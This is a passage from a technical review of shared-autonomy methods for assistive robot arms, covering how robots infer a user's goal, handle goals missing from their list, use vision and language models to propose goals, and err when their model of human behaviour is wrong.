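For a perfectly direct movement, the excess cost is zero and the estimate of β is infinite. Zurek and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant λ to the excess cost, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that small values of β are more likely. The constant also makes the robot wait at the start. With λ = 5, even a perfect user gets no help until n exceeds 10.

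If β is below a threshold for every listed goal, the robot asks the user to teach it the missing one. The user demonstrates the task a few times by controlling the robot directly. As Zurek and colleagues describe in a workshop version of the paper, a neural network then learns a cost function by lowering the cost of the demonstrated movements and raising the cost of other movements that currently have a low cost. The robot adds the new goal to the list and can then infer it like any other. A cost function can describe how to pour from a cup as well as where to put it, so the list can contain skills as well as positions.

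### The case study and the simulator study

Zurek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated assistive arm with seven joints. The user steered it with eight keys, six for moving the hand and two for rotating it. The robot's list of goals contained two positions, one green and one purple. An expert moved the hand to the green goal, then to a red goal that was not on the list, and then poured from a cup at another unlisted location.

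They compared the method with an older form of blending that fixes β at 1 and, like the blending in the feeding experiment, bases the robot's share on the distance to the goal.

On the way to the green goal, the estimated β for that goal rose steadily and the robot gradually took over. On the way to the red goal, β was slightly higher for green than for purple, but too low for the robot to get any control. The older method predicted the green goal in both tasks with unlisted goals. The expert's path passed near the green goal, so the robot took control and the expert had to steer against the robot.

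The researchers also calculated what would happen if the robot's share depended on the belief instead. With N listed goals, they used

α = (N × belief in the likeliest goal − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

which is 0 when all goals are equally likely and 1 when the assistant is certain. Along an optimal path to the red goal, the belief in one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. This rule would have given the robot complete control and sent the hand to the wrong place. The researchers therefore chose the distance rule for the user study, as the more robust alternative.

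Eleven people, most with a technical background, then tried direct control, the older blending and the new method in the same simulator. The COVID-19 pandemic prevented tests on a physical arm. Before each task, participants watched a reference movement. Error was the sum of squared differences between that movement and their own, and effort was the number of key presses.

For the listed goal, the new method reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and error (p = 0.0013) compared with direct control and did about as well as the older blending method. For the two unlisted tasks, it required significantly less effort (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005) than the older method. This advantage came from leaving users in control, since the new method is practically the same as direct control when β is low.

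Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task and tried again. For the red goal, the learned assistance took less effort than direct control but did not reduce error or improve smoothness, perhaps because the task was already simple. For pouring, the researchers report that it outperformed direct control, with statistically significant gains in effort (p < 0.0001) and smoothness (p = 0.0054), but they give no test for error. People rated the assistance well in the unlisted tasks only after this learning. Before it, they gave low ratings to all three methods, including the one that correctly left control to the user.

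The smoothness results are easy to misread. The researchers measured smoothness by adding up the squared speeds along the movement, with lower totals counting as better. In the pouring task, the older blending appeared to do best on this measure even though it was forcing people to the wrong goal and preventing them from pouring. A robot with a large share of control smooths out the user's uneven key presses even when it is going to the wrong place. A smooth path is a benefit only if the task gets done, so smoothness has to be judged together with error.

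### Noisy users and nearby goals

A user with an excess cost of 10 may want an unlisted object, or may want a listed one and steer badly. The formula gives β = 0.6 in both cases. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely noisy user with a listed goal may look like someone doing something new. This is a serious limitation for an assistive arm, because someone whose hand shakes may need the help most and would be among the first to lose it. If the arm tolerated more excess cost, it would keep helping such users, but it would also fail to detect more unlisted goals.

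How much waste the method tolerates depends on the scale of the cost function. Take the table example with the cup missing from the list, and count each centimetre of path as a cost of 0.2, to match the earlier β. Suppose the hand moves at 10 cm per second and the software counts two time steps per second in two dimensions. Leaving out λ, the formula then simplifies to

β = distance travelled ÷ detour

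If the user moves the hand straight toward the cup, the robot's share of control, which it uses to pull toward the block, is 0.71 after 15 cm, 0.53 after 30 cm, and still 0.20 when the hand reaches the cup. If the cost per centimetre is 1 instead of 0.2, β is five times lower and the robot never intervenes. A designer can adjust a hand-written cost until the method works well, but a cost function learned from demonstrations may have a different scale for each task.

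Even the stricter scale fails when an unlisted object is close to a listed one. Suppose both are 50 cm away and 10 degrees apart, like the pair in the previous section, and the user reaches for the unlisted one. Halfway there, the hand has made a detour of only 0.7 cm compared with a straight path to the listed object, and the robot's share is 0.85. The share falls to 0.13 by the time the hand arrives, but the robot has pulled toward the wrong object for much of the way. If the unlisted object is directly behind the listed one, like the spoon behind the cup, there is no detour until the hand passes the cup.

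Jonnavittula and colleagues derive the size of this error for their own method, in which the robot has learned an old goal and the user now wants a new one. If the user and the robot each pull in proportion to the distance from their goal, the hand stops where the pulls cancel:

distance from the new goal = α × distance between the two goals

With the goals 9 cm apart and α = 0.6, the hand stops 5.4 cm short. That is the outcome if the robot is completely fooled. When it is not, its expected share falls with the distance D between the goals, in proportion to

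e^(−D² ÷ (2 × (σ_old² + σ_new²)))

where σ_old and σ_new measure how noisily the user steered toward each goal. A distant new goal is therefore easy to recognize, and confusing two goals in almost the same place does little harm. The largest errors occur in between, when the new goal is close enough to pass for the old one but far enough away for the difference to matter. In simulations and on an arm with a simulated user, the measured errors agreed closely with the predicted limit or stayed below it.

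In this analysis, noise can increase or reduce the robot's error for a new goal. If people steered noisily toward the old goal, the robot learns to accept a wider range of movements as familiar, and the error grows. Noisy steering toward the new goal reduces the error because those movements are less like any the robot has learned from.

Another weakness is that β summarizes the whole movement. If the user steers straight past the cup to reach the spoon 20 cm behind it, the hand has travelled 70 cm, which is a detour of 40 cm if the goal is the cup. On the first scale, β is 1.75, so the robot still has a share of 0.43 and uses it to pull the hand back toward the cup. The first 50 cm fitted the cup perfectly and outweigh the last 20 cm.

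Users who change their minds face a similar problem even when both goals are on the list. In one experiment in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), monkeys controlled a robot through a brain-machine interface, and the target jumped to another possible location when the robot was about halfway there. By then, the system had often already assigned most of its confidence to the old target, so its corrections could override the monkeys' steering toward the new one.

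*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in a person's goal in a simulated kitchen with up to 30 recipes. The robot keeps several candidate sequences of the person's actions and checks whether each is plausible under a bank of known behaviours. When it detects a change, it revises which past actions it treats as relevant. It identified the new recipe faster than three other methods, but that recipe still had to be on its list. Using only recent actions makes any of these checks quicker to respond but leaves less evidence to average out the noise.

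### Later tests and alternatives

Jonnavittula and colleagues also tested Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy on a physical arm. Ten people used it to drop a lemon into a pan, pour in soup from a can, and stir with a spatula. When they first poured, the assistant knew only the lemon task, and when they first stirred, it knew only the lemon and pouring tasks. In both cases the robot's average share of control stayed close to 0.6, the maximum the researchers allowed, although an assistant that recognized the tasks as new would have handed over control. People also took significantly longer to finish.

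This result contradicts the simulator study but is not conclusive. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method and had to build much of that rival themselves, including the learning of the cost functions. The tasks also overlap, since the lemon and the can both have to go to the middle of the pan, and a measure of fit has the most trouble with overlapping tasks. Differences in the scale of the learned costs may also have contributed. The result does at least show that the threshold of β = 1 does not transfer automatically from two hand-written goals to learned kitchen skills.

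The SARI method uses neither a list of goals nor a cost function. One neural network learns to imitate what the user did in past sessions, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell that behaviour from artificially distorted versions of it. The robot's share of control depends on the discriminator's score for how familiar the user's latest input is in the current position. Because the score uses only the latest input, earlier inputs that matched a known task don't mask a later change of direction. In the kitchen study, the robot's average share of control on the new tasks was significantly lower with SARI than with Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy, and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

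In an earlier study with ten other people, the same network learned through repetition to help with an unfamiliar task. The user had to guide the arm through the first few attempts at opening a drawer. After six attempts, the robot helped enough to reduce the user's effort significantly.

SARI also kept helping a simulated user open a familiar drawer as the researchers added increasing noise to the steering. An alternative that measured its confidence by how much its own predictions varied was too sensitive. After five examples of the simulated user lifting a glass, small deviations from those examples made it withhold help most of the time. These tests cover a limited range of artificial noise. The researchers tried SARI with only one disabled user, for an hour, on tasks the robot already knew, so noisy steering remains largely untested with the people it would affect.

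Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, most directly measure what happens when the true goal is missing from the list. They study goal recognition, in which software watches someone move and infers the destination but gives no help. In 200 simulated runs, they removed the true destination from the list and left three wrong ones. A method that runs one Kalman filter (a standard tracking algorithm) per goal assigned at least 90% confidence to a wrong destination in every run. A particle filter, which represents the belief with many weighted guesses, did so in 38% of runs.

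Their own method did so in only 3%. It learns how people or vehicles typically move toward a destination using a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates examples by removing noise. For each candidate destination, it generates full paths that match the movement so far as closely as possible, then compares the candidates by how well their paths match.

The 3% figure makes the improvement look larger than it is. On average, the method still assigned 80% probability to the wrong destination it rated most likely, compared with 82% for the particle filter. An assistant that starts helping at 80%, like Fu and colleagues' system, would often have helped toward the wrong place. Better models of movement can make the probabilities less extreme, but they still have to sum to one over the destinations on the list.

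A longer list would leave out fewer goals, but it can also make the inference less accurate. When Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant destinations to a list of two that included the true one, their method's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Its average peak confidence also fell, from 91% to 60%, so a planner that used the belief would have some warning that the inference was less reliable.

Closed lists of goals remain common. *GRAIL* (2026), a goal-recognition method based on imitation, describes a known, finite set of goals as the standard assumption in its field and leaves unknown goals to future work. *GUIDER* (2026) drops the fixed list of objects and estimates probabilities over all the grasps feasible in the scene. It can therefore handle an object that nobody listed, but it cannot represent a goal that isn't a grasp, such as pushing a drawer shut.

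Fu and colleagues combine a check for missing goals with a way of finding new ones. If the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's motion for every candidate goal, the robot does not help, and a language model uses the mismatch when it next proposes goals. The check detects a user who is moving away from everything on the list, but it would miss the user heading for the unlisted cup, because the cup's direction differs from the block's by only 37 degrees at the start.

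## Letting vision and language models propose the goals

A vision model can identify the objects on a table, and a language model can suggest what people usually do with them. Since 2025, several systems have used these models to build the set of candidate goals while the robot is running, or to work without a set.

### Objects found by a camera

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* introduces VOSA (Vision-Only Shared Autonomy), which treats every visible object as a possible goal. A depth camera on the robot's wrist records the scene as a cloud of points. The software removes the table and the background, counts the remaining objects with an off-the-shelf detector and divides the points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. The system uses only the detector's count, so mislabelling a bottle as a vase doesn't affect the goals.

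For each object, VOSA then calculates

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

where agreement is 1 if the user steers straight toward the object at full strength and −1 if they steer straight away from it. The robot's share α rises with the highest confidence, up to a maximum of 0.8. Unlike a belief, these scores do not have to sum to one. But distance counts for so much that an object right next to the hand still has a confidence of 0.4 when the user pushes directly away from it.

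Eighteen people tried VOSA, direct control, and the same assistance with a researcher-prepared list of object positions. On a pick-and-place task where the list was complete, VOSA was significantly faster than direct control and came within 10.5% of the time with the list. In a second task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and the list contained only those two. The robot kept pulling toward one or the other, and one participant thought it was "stuck in an infinite loop". People did significantly worse with this list than with direct control, whereas VOSA detected the third object and avoided the problem. In a third task, the drinks that the robot had to shelve changed position, but the outdated list did about as well as VOSA, so a wrong position was much less harmful than a missing goal.

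VOSA finds objects but does not work out what to do with them. It can help someone grasp a bottle, but it cannot represent pouring from it, and the researchers still had to specify where objects could be put down.

### One guess, then full automation

*Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) infers actions as well as objects. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists possible tasks in the scene, each combining an object with one of eight skills, such as picking up, pouring or pushing a door open. Once the user has steered for a while, a second model uses a series of camera images to pick the most likely task. If someone carries a jar of pasta toward a cooking pot and a laptop, and the laptop is closer, a method based on distance would choose the laptop, but the vision-language model can use the fact that people pour pasta into pots.

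Casper asks the model the same question several times in parallel, and the robot announces a guess only if enough of the answers agree. If the user confirms the guess with a key press, the robot carries out the whole skill by itself. Casper made more wrong predictions when it didn't check whether the answers agreed.

In one study, 13 people used a mobile robot to fetch and pour pasta, carry toys through doors and open doors in different ways. With Casper, they succeeded in 88.9% of the tasks and took 218.5 seconds on average, compared with 76.4% and 256 seconds under direct control. Two older methods that chose the object from the robot's motion had success rates of only 40% and 45%, even though Casper's model supplied the skill for them.

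Models still made errors in more recent tests. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a few camera frames and a note of the completed steps, and asked for both the current action and its purpose. Someone who picks up an apple, for example, may want to put it on a plate or hand it to a person. The paper scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the correct description, with 1 for a perfect match. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.58 for actions and 0.55 for purposes. The paper's own model, trained on 5,500 annotated robot recordings, scored 0.83 and 0.82, but only 0.73 and 0.72 when neither the action description nor the purpose description had appeared in its training data.

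Their trained model scored 0.78 at the very start of an action and 0.86 near the end, so much of the prediction comes from the scene and the earlier steps rather than the user's current movement. This lets a robot help early when people do what is usual in such a scene, but it is a disadvantage when they do not. On a physical robot, neither of the two general-purpose GPT models inferred a usable goal when the operator wanted to sweep up trash. Jia and colleagues note that their own model lacks a reliable measure of its confidence.

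### Pretrained policies in place of a list

If the user says the goal aloud, the robot doesn't need to guess it. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator names an object, such as a valve, and the software finds it in the camera image and guides the robot's hand toward it. Two other systems pass the user's words to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

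Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend the movements of such a model with the user's joystick input. The robot has full control whenever the user lets go. When the user steers, one version sets α to 0, another sets it to 0.5, and a third uses

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the user's command and the model's. The robot's share is 0.95 if they differ by 60 degrees, 0.5 at a right angle and 0.05 at 120 degrees.

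Thirteen people used SAPS on a physical arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They succeeded in 64% to 77% of attempts, depending on the version of SAPS, compared with 34.5% under direct control. The model alone succeeded in 8.3%. Participants saw the robot only through a webcam, which makes direct control harder. In simulation, the version with a fixed α of 0.5 did no better than direct control. One task required steady movement against the model's commands, and at α = 0.5 equal and opposite commands cancel out.

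Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, use the joystick input as evidence about the movement the user wants:

P(movement | joystick input) ∝ P(joystick input | movement) × P(movement)

This again applies Bayes' rule, but to movements instead of goals. The pretrained model supplies the last term, so a movement it would rarely produce starts with a low probability. The model makes the large movements alone, and the system asks the user to step in when the hand is about to grasp or release something.

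Seventeen newcomers used Assistron to rearrange objects to match a picture. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks, compared with 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% when they could only give the model spoken instructions. They took slightly longer with Assistron than with the joystick (324.5 seconds against 305.9), but had to steer or speak for only 56.5% of that time. They found Assistron easier to use than the joystick but trusted it less.

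These systems have no candidate set, but the model's training limits them in a similar way. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object at least 15 cm from its usual place in a simulated task, the model's success rate fell to 22.9%. With an expert user correcting it, the rate was about 94%. Corrections work less well when the model is pursuing the wrong task. In one of Assistron's runs, the user had opened a drawer and asked the robot to put a grape in it, but the robot stayed at the drawer until the user steered it away. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a joystick cannot reliably fix a misunderstood instruction, and that their method may work against a user whose correction is unlike anything the model would do.

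### Goals as a particle filter

Fu and colleagues keep an explicit list of goals but let a language model rewrite it as the task goes on. They describe their method as a particle filter in which each goal is a weighted guess. In these terms, an ordinary assistant is a particle filter with a fixed list of goals.

The software first turns the camera image into a text description of the objects and their positions. The language model receives this text and the goals that the user has already completed or rejected. It proposes goals in many parallel calls, and each goal combines an action and an object, such as opening the oven. The software then groups proposals that differ only in wording.

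The software then goes through the proposals one at a time until the estimated coverage reaches 95%:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once ÷ number of proposals so far)

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. If many species turned up only once, the next animal may well belong to a species not yet seen. Here it estimates the probability that the next proposal will repeat an earlier one.

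Suppose the language model is given the table from the earlier examples. It first proposes pushing the block aside and turning the cup over, and never repeats either. By the fortieth proposal, these are the only two goals that have come up just once, so the coverage reaches 1 − 2/40 = 95%. The software drops these two goals and uses the counts of the others as the starting belief.

| Proposed goal | Times proposed | Starting belief |
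|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 18 | 47% |
| Pick up the canteen | 12 | 32% |
| Pick up the spoon | 8 | 21% |
| Push the block aside | 1 | dropped |
| Turn the cup over | 1 | dropped |

Next, the user's input changes the weights:

new weight ∝ e^(β × (cos θ + 1)) × old weight

where θ is the angle between the joystick input, averaged over one second, and the motion the robot would make for that goal. If the user steers straight at the cup, the canteen soon loses almost all its probability. But the spoon is directly behind the cup, so both keep the ratio of 18 to 8 that the language model gave them. The belief settles at 69% for the cup, and the robot does nothing because its threshold is 80%. If the model had proposed the cup 22 times and the spoon 4 times, the same joystick input would have raised the belief in the cup to 85%, and the robot would have started to help with the cup.

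No weight can exceed 0.95, so the robot can recover more easily from a mistake or a change of mind. With two goals, the evidence has to favor the other goal by a factor of 19 to bring a 95% belief down to 50%. From 99.99%, the factor would be 9,999, and reaching it would take about three times as long at a steady rate of evidence. The cap does not solve the problem caused by making the beliefs sum to one over the listed goals, because 95% is still well above the threshold for helping.

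The check described in the previous section withholds help when the user's input points away from the robot's motion for every candidate goal. It also catches cases where the robot has the right goal but moves wrongly for it. When the robot does help, it contributes only 0.1 of the combined motion command, and only the user opens and closes the gripper. If the robot pulls directly against the user at the same speed, the hand still moves in the user's direction at 80% of that speed.

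The language model also writes the code for the robot's motions. If the robot has no skill for a goal, it moves straight toward the object. The robot records how the user completes the task, and the model uses that recording to write a new skill or improve an existing one.

### The study with twelve people

Fu and colleagues compared their method with direct control, SAPS and Casper. Each of the 12 participants sat next to the robot and used a joystick to do household tasks in three tabletop scenes, with 90 seconds for each task. For the first two scenes, the researchers trained the SAPS model on ten extra demonstrations of each task and gave Casper and the new method the same library of skills. They provided no extra training or ready-made skills for the third scene. SAPS had an advantage in all three scenes because users told it the goal aloud.

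In the first two scenes, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new method than with SAPS or Casper. Their success rate and total time were similar to those with direct control, but they spent less time operating the joystick.

Eleven of the 12 users preferred the new method, and the other preferred direct control. Users said that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that SAPS "often resisted their inputs". Eight ranked SAPS last. Casper commits to a single guess, so each wrong guess interrupts the user, who has to override it and continue until the robot guesses correctly. The new method also helps with only the most likely goal, but a wrong guess adds a weak pull that the user can overcome. The study does not show how much of the preference comes from better guesses and how much from the low α, because the methods differed in both.

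Casper and SAPS had both beaten direct control in their own studies. The results probably differ partly because direct control was harder in those studies, one of which used a mobile robot and the other a webcam view. In Assistron's study, the people who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with assistance, which fits this explanation. Fu and colleagues also ran Casper on a different language model from the one its developers had used, which may have affected its guesses.

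In the third scene, the new method had no skills at first, so users had to do the whole task themselves. By the third attempt, all of them succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But users did not get three attempts with SAPS, so part of the improvement may come from practice.

The robot used printed markers on the objects to identify and locate them, so the study did not test errors in recognizing them. The researchers also chose the tasks. A language model is likely to propose ordinary household tasks, and the study does not show what happens when someone wants something unusual.

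### What 95% coverage means

The coverage estimate describes the language model's proposals, not the user's wishes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same statistic and defines the missing part as what "the samplers have not yet drawn". If the language model never suggests turning a cup over, coverage can reach 100% without including that goal, no matter how often the user wants it.

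Language models often repeat themselves, which widens the gap. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. If a model always answered 42, its estimated coverage would reach 100% on the second call, though it had tried only one of the hundred numbers. Using several models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended questions had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Neither paper tested goals for a robot, but proposing goals through parallel calls relies on the same kind of variety.

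Jang and colleagues also found that asking a model once for the whole distribution of answers to a survey question, a possible remedy, came more than twice as close to the real results as pooling many separate answers. A robot could likewise ask a model once for a list of goals with probabilities, including unlikely ones.

Even as a measure of what the language model would propose, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for N independent draws. Except with probability γ, the error is at most

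1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

For 40 proposals and γ = 0.05, this bound is 0.83, so it guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 10,000 proposals. The typical error is much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee also assumes a fixed number of draws, whereas Fu and colleagues stop as soon as the estimate looks good enough.

The stopping rule, applied literally, can end sampling after two proposals. If both are the same, no goal has a count of one, so the coverage is 100%. This would happen at least a quarter of the time with a language model that proposes one goal half the time. The list would then contain only that goal, with its belief capped at 95%, and the robot would help with it whenever the user steered within 90 degrees of its motion. Requiring a minimum number of proposals would prevent this.

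Dropping rare proposals can help because irrelevant candidates can make the inference less accurate, as Anschel and Keren found. But it also removes unusual goals that the model proposed. The assistant's initial belief in each remaining goal then reflects how often the model proposes it.

An earlier particle filter avoids that last effect. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how people guess the word that someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Their program proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then gives each proposal the weight

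P(goal) × P(actions | goal) ÷ P(proposing the goal)

Suppose two goals are equally common and fit the actions equally well, but the model proposes one nine times as often. Dividing each goal's number of proposals by its chance of being proposed corrects for this. Nine divided by 0.9 and one divided by 0.1 both give 10, so the two goals get the same probability. If the counts were used as starting weights instead, the probabilities would be 90% and 10%. The correction needs a separate estimate of how common each goal is, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took from word frequencies. A household robot would have to learn this from its user. Reweighting also can't recover a goal that the model never proposed.

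When the user wants to turn the cup over, the hand approaches it much as it would to pick it up. The input therefore fits a goal on the list, and the robot helps usefully at first, but it then has the wrong skill for the rest of the task. At α = 0.1 the user can still finish, but if the software labels the recording as picking up the cup, the language model could use it to rewrite a skill that was working.

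## When the model of the user's behaviour is wrong

Even when the user's goal is among those the assistant considers, a wrong model of how people act can make the assistant confident in the wrong one. The noisily rational user model allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random and assumes that serious ones are rare. Many real mistakes are systematic, and if a user makes the same one every time, observing them for longer will not average it out.

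### One direction at a time

In the table example, a user who wanted the cup began by moving the hand 30 cm straight ahead. The assistant favoured the block because it compared this movement with straight paths. But suppose the joystick controls only forward and backward motion in one mode and only sideways motion in another. The user then cannot take a straight path to the cup. Their shortest route is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, which includes the 30 cm they have already moved.

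If the assistant measures distances along these two directions instead, with β still at 0.2 per centimetre, its belief changes completely:

| Movement so far | Paths the model assumes | Cup | Block | Canteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm ahead | Straight | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 30 cm ahead | One direction at a time | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 cm ahead, then 10 cm right | Straight | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| 30 cm ahead, then 10 cm right | One direction at a time | 96% | 2% | 2% |

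All three objects are 40 cm ahead, so under the corrected model the forward movement is not evidence for any of them. The first 10 cm to the right is then almost enough to identify the goal, while the straight-path model still does not distinguish between the cup and the block.

### Slips at the interface

A designer at least knows which directions each mode controls, but not which input the user meant to give. In 2021, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, modelled two errors that can come between an intention and the signal the robot receives. The user may misremember which input does what, or may remember correctly but produce a different input. Participants used a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments operate with their breath. It has four inputs: a hard sip, a soft sip, a hard puff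 and a soft puff. The system calculates

P(intended action | measured input) ∝ P(intended action) × sum over inputs of (P(measured input | intended input) × P(intended input | intended action))

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward, a hard puff switches modes, and the user remembers this perfectly. At the current position, the user wants to move forward 90% of the time and switch modes 10% of the time. If 20% of soft puffs come out hard and 90% of hard puffs register correctly, then after a measured hard puff, moving forward has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and switching modes has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The odds are two to one that the user meant to move forward.

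Gopinath and colleagues measured both kinds of error for each of ten participants, who then steered a simulated point along a given path. When the system was sure enough that an input was unintended, one version blocked it and another replaced it with the input the user probably meant. Replacement made participants significantly faster and more successful, but with blocking they took longer than with no help. One likely reason is that two mode switches in the wrong direction have the same effect as one in the right direction, so unassisted users sometimes reached the right mode by repeating their mistake.

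The system had the path, which determined which action made sense at each moment. If it also had to infer the goal, the first term in the formula would depend on its belief about that goal, and a wrong belief could lead it to replace inputs the user intended.

### False beliefs about the robot

Users can also give the input they intend but be wrong about its effect. Suppose the arm coasts for 4 cm after the user releases the joystick, but a new user expects it to stop at once. They let go at the cup, and the hand slides past it toward the spoon. With β = 0.2, the assistant now gives the spoon 83% of the belief it splits between the two objects. If it has an 80% threshold, it could start pulling the hand further from the cup.

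Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed treating such actions as nearly optimal for the machine as the user imagines it. Their method first uses tasks with known goals to estimate how the user thinks the machine works. On a new task, it then infers where the user expected the latest input to lead and takes the action that actually leads there, without needing a list of possible goals.

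In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and a slower version of the game explained their inputs better than the real one. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

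Reddy and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that they had estimated the players' beliefs accurately. But the assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which gives any player more time to react, whatever they believe about gravity. The study does not separate the two effects.

### The short-sighted user

Some people know the machine well but do not plan far enough ahead. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates such a person on a small grid with two rewards. The person looks at most four steps ahead and sees only the nearer reward, so they walk to it however much more the farther one is worth to them. An assistant that models this person as noisily rational would assume they had considered both rewards, and so infer that the nearer one cannot be worth much less than the farther one.

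For a simple calculation, suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely at first. Either the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, or the reverse. The first is true. With β = 1, and leaving out the cost of walking, the noisily rational model gives

P(goes to the near reward | near = 1, far = 4) = e^1 ÷ (e^1 + e^4) = 5%

P(goes to the near reward | near = 4, far = 1) = e^4 ÷ (e^4 + e^1) = 95%

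After seeing the person walk to the near reward, the robot therefore assigns 95% probability to the wrong possibility. If its model correctly represented how far ahead the person looks, its belief would stay at 50%, because this person would go to the near reward in either case. The wrong model thus leaves the robot with a less accurate belief than if it had made no inference. A lower β would reduce the error, but any β above zero still moves the belief in the wrong direction.

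Chan and colleagues compared the harm from a person's irrationality with the harm from a robot misreading it. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the robot had the right model of the person, the kind of irrationality made relatively little difference. Treating everyone as noisily rational did far more harm, and could leave the robot worse off than if it had kept its starting belief.

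With the right model, irrational people's goals could even be easier to infer than rational people's. In one grid, a rational person always takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their choice reveals its value. The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, which is 1.386 for a robot that has learned nothing. The loss was 1.383 after the robot watched a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but 0.690 after it watched one who planned only three.

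The robot's model did not have to be exact, and in many cases it was enough to know the kind of irrationality without knowing its strength. These results come entirely from simulated people, partly because nobody can check an inferred reward against what a real person values. Real people also combine several biases, so even the kind of irrationality may be hard to identify.

### Options the person did not have

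The short-sighted person never considered the far reward, but the robot assumed they had considered and rejected it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the general form of this error. The choice set is the set of options the person chose from, and the robot has to guess what it contained.

In one supermarket example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and doesn't notice a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

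Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter depends on whether the person had access to the best option across both the real set and the set the robot assumed, and the number depends on how the two sets differ. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
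|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

There is no class B1, because the robot's set has to contain the best option that the person lacked. The figures come from simulations on four small grids, where the robot had to learn how much a person dislikes lava and long routes. The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret, including one of 24.7.

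In one B3 example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot assumes the person could instead have taken several shorter routes with less lava, and it leaves out the other bad route. The person's choice is the worst in this assumed set, so the robot infers that they prefer long routes and as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of what they want.

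The researchers say that this reversal can happen only in B3, but they assume that the person has at least two options in B2. The supermarket example falls in B2 because the shopper noticed only one packet, and the inference is still the reverse of the truth.

A1 and A2 have equal and opposite regrets because exchanging the two sets turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would choose the same option from either set. They suggest that designers err toward a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. However, this can produce B2 errors when the person lacks the best option. For the joystick user, a diagonal movement would be best, but neither mode allows it. The assistant should therefore remove from the assumed set the movements that the user's current mode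 rules out.

If the person does something outside the assumed set, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe action. It can't detect any of the five classes this way.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can, but that certain assumptions rule this out. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This divergence is zero when the model gives every action the same probability as the person does, and grows as the probabilities differ. The robot in their analysis picks the single reward that best explains the data.

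Their negative result holds for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations. However small the allowed divergence from the robot's model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within it and for whom the robot's squared error is still more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the exact actions the robot observes.

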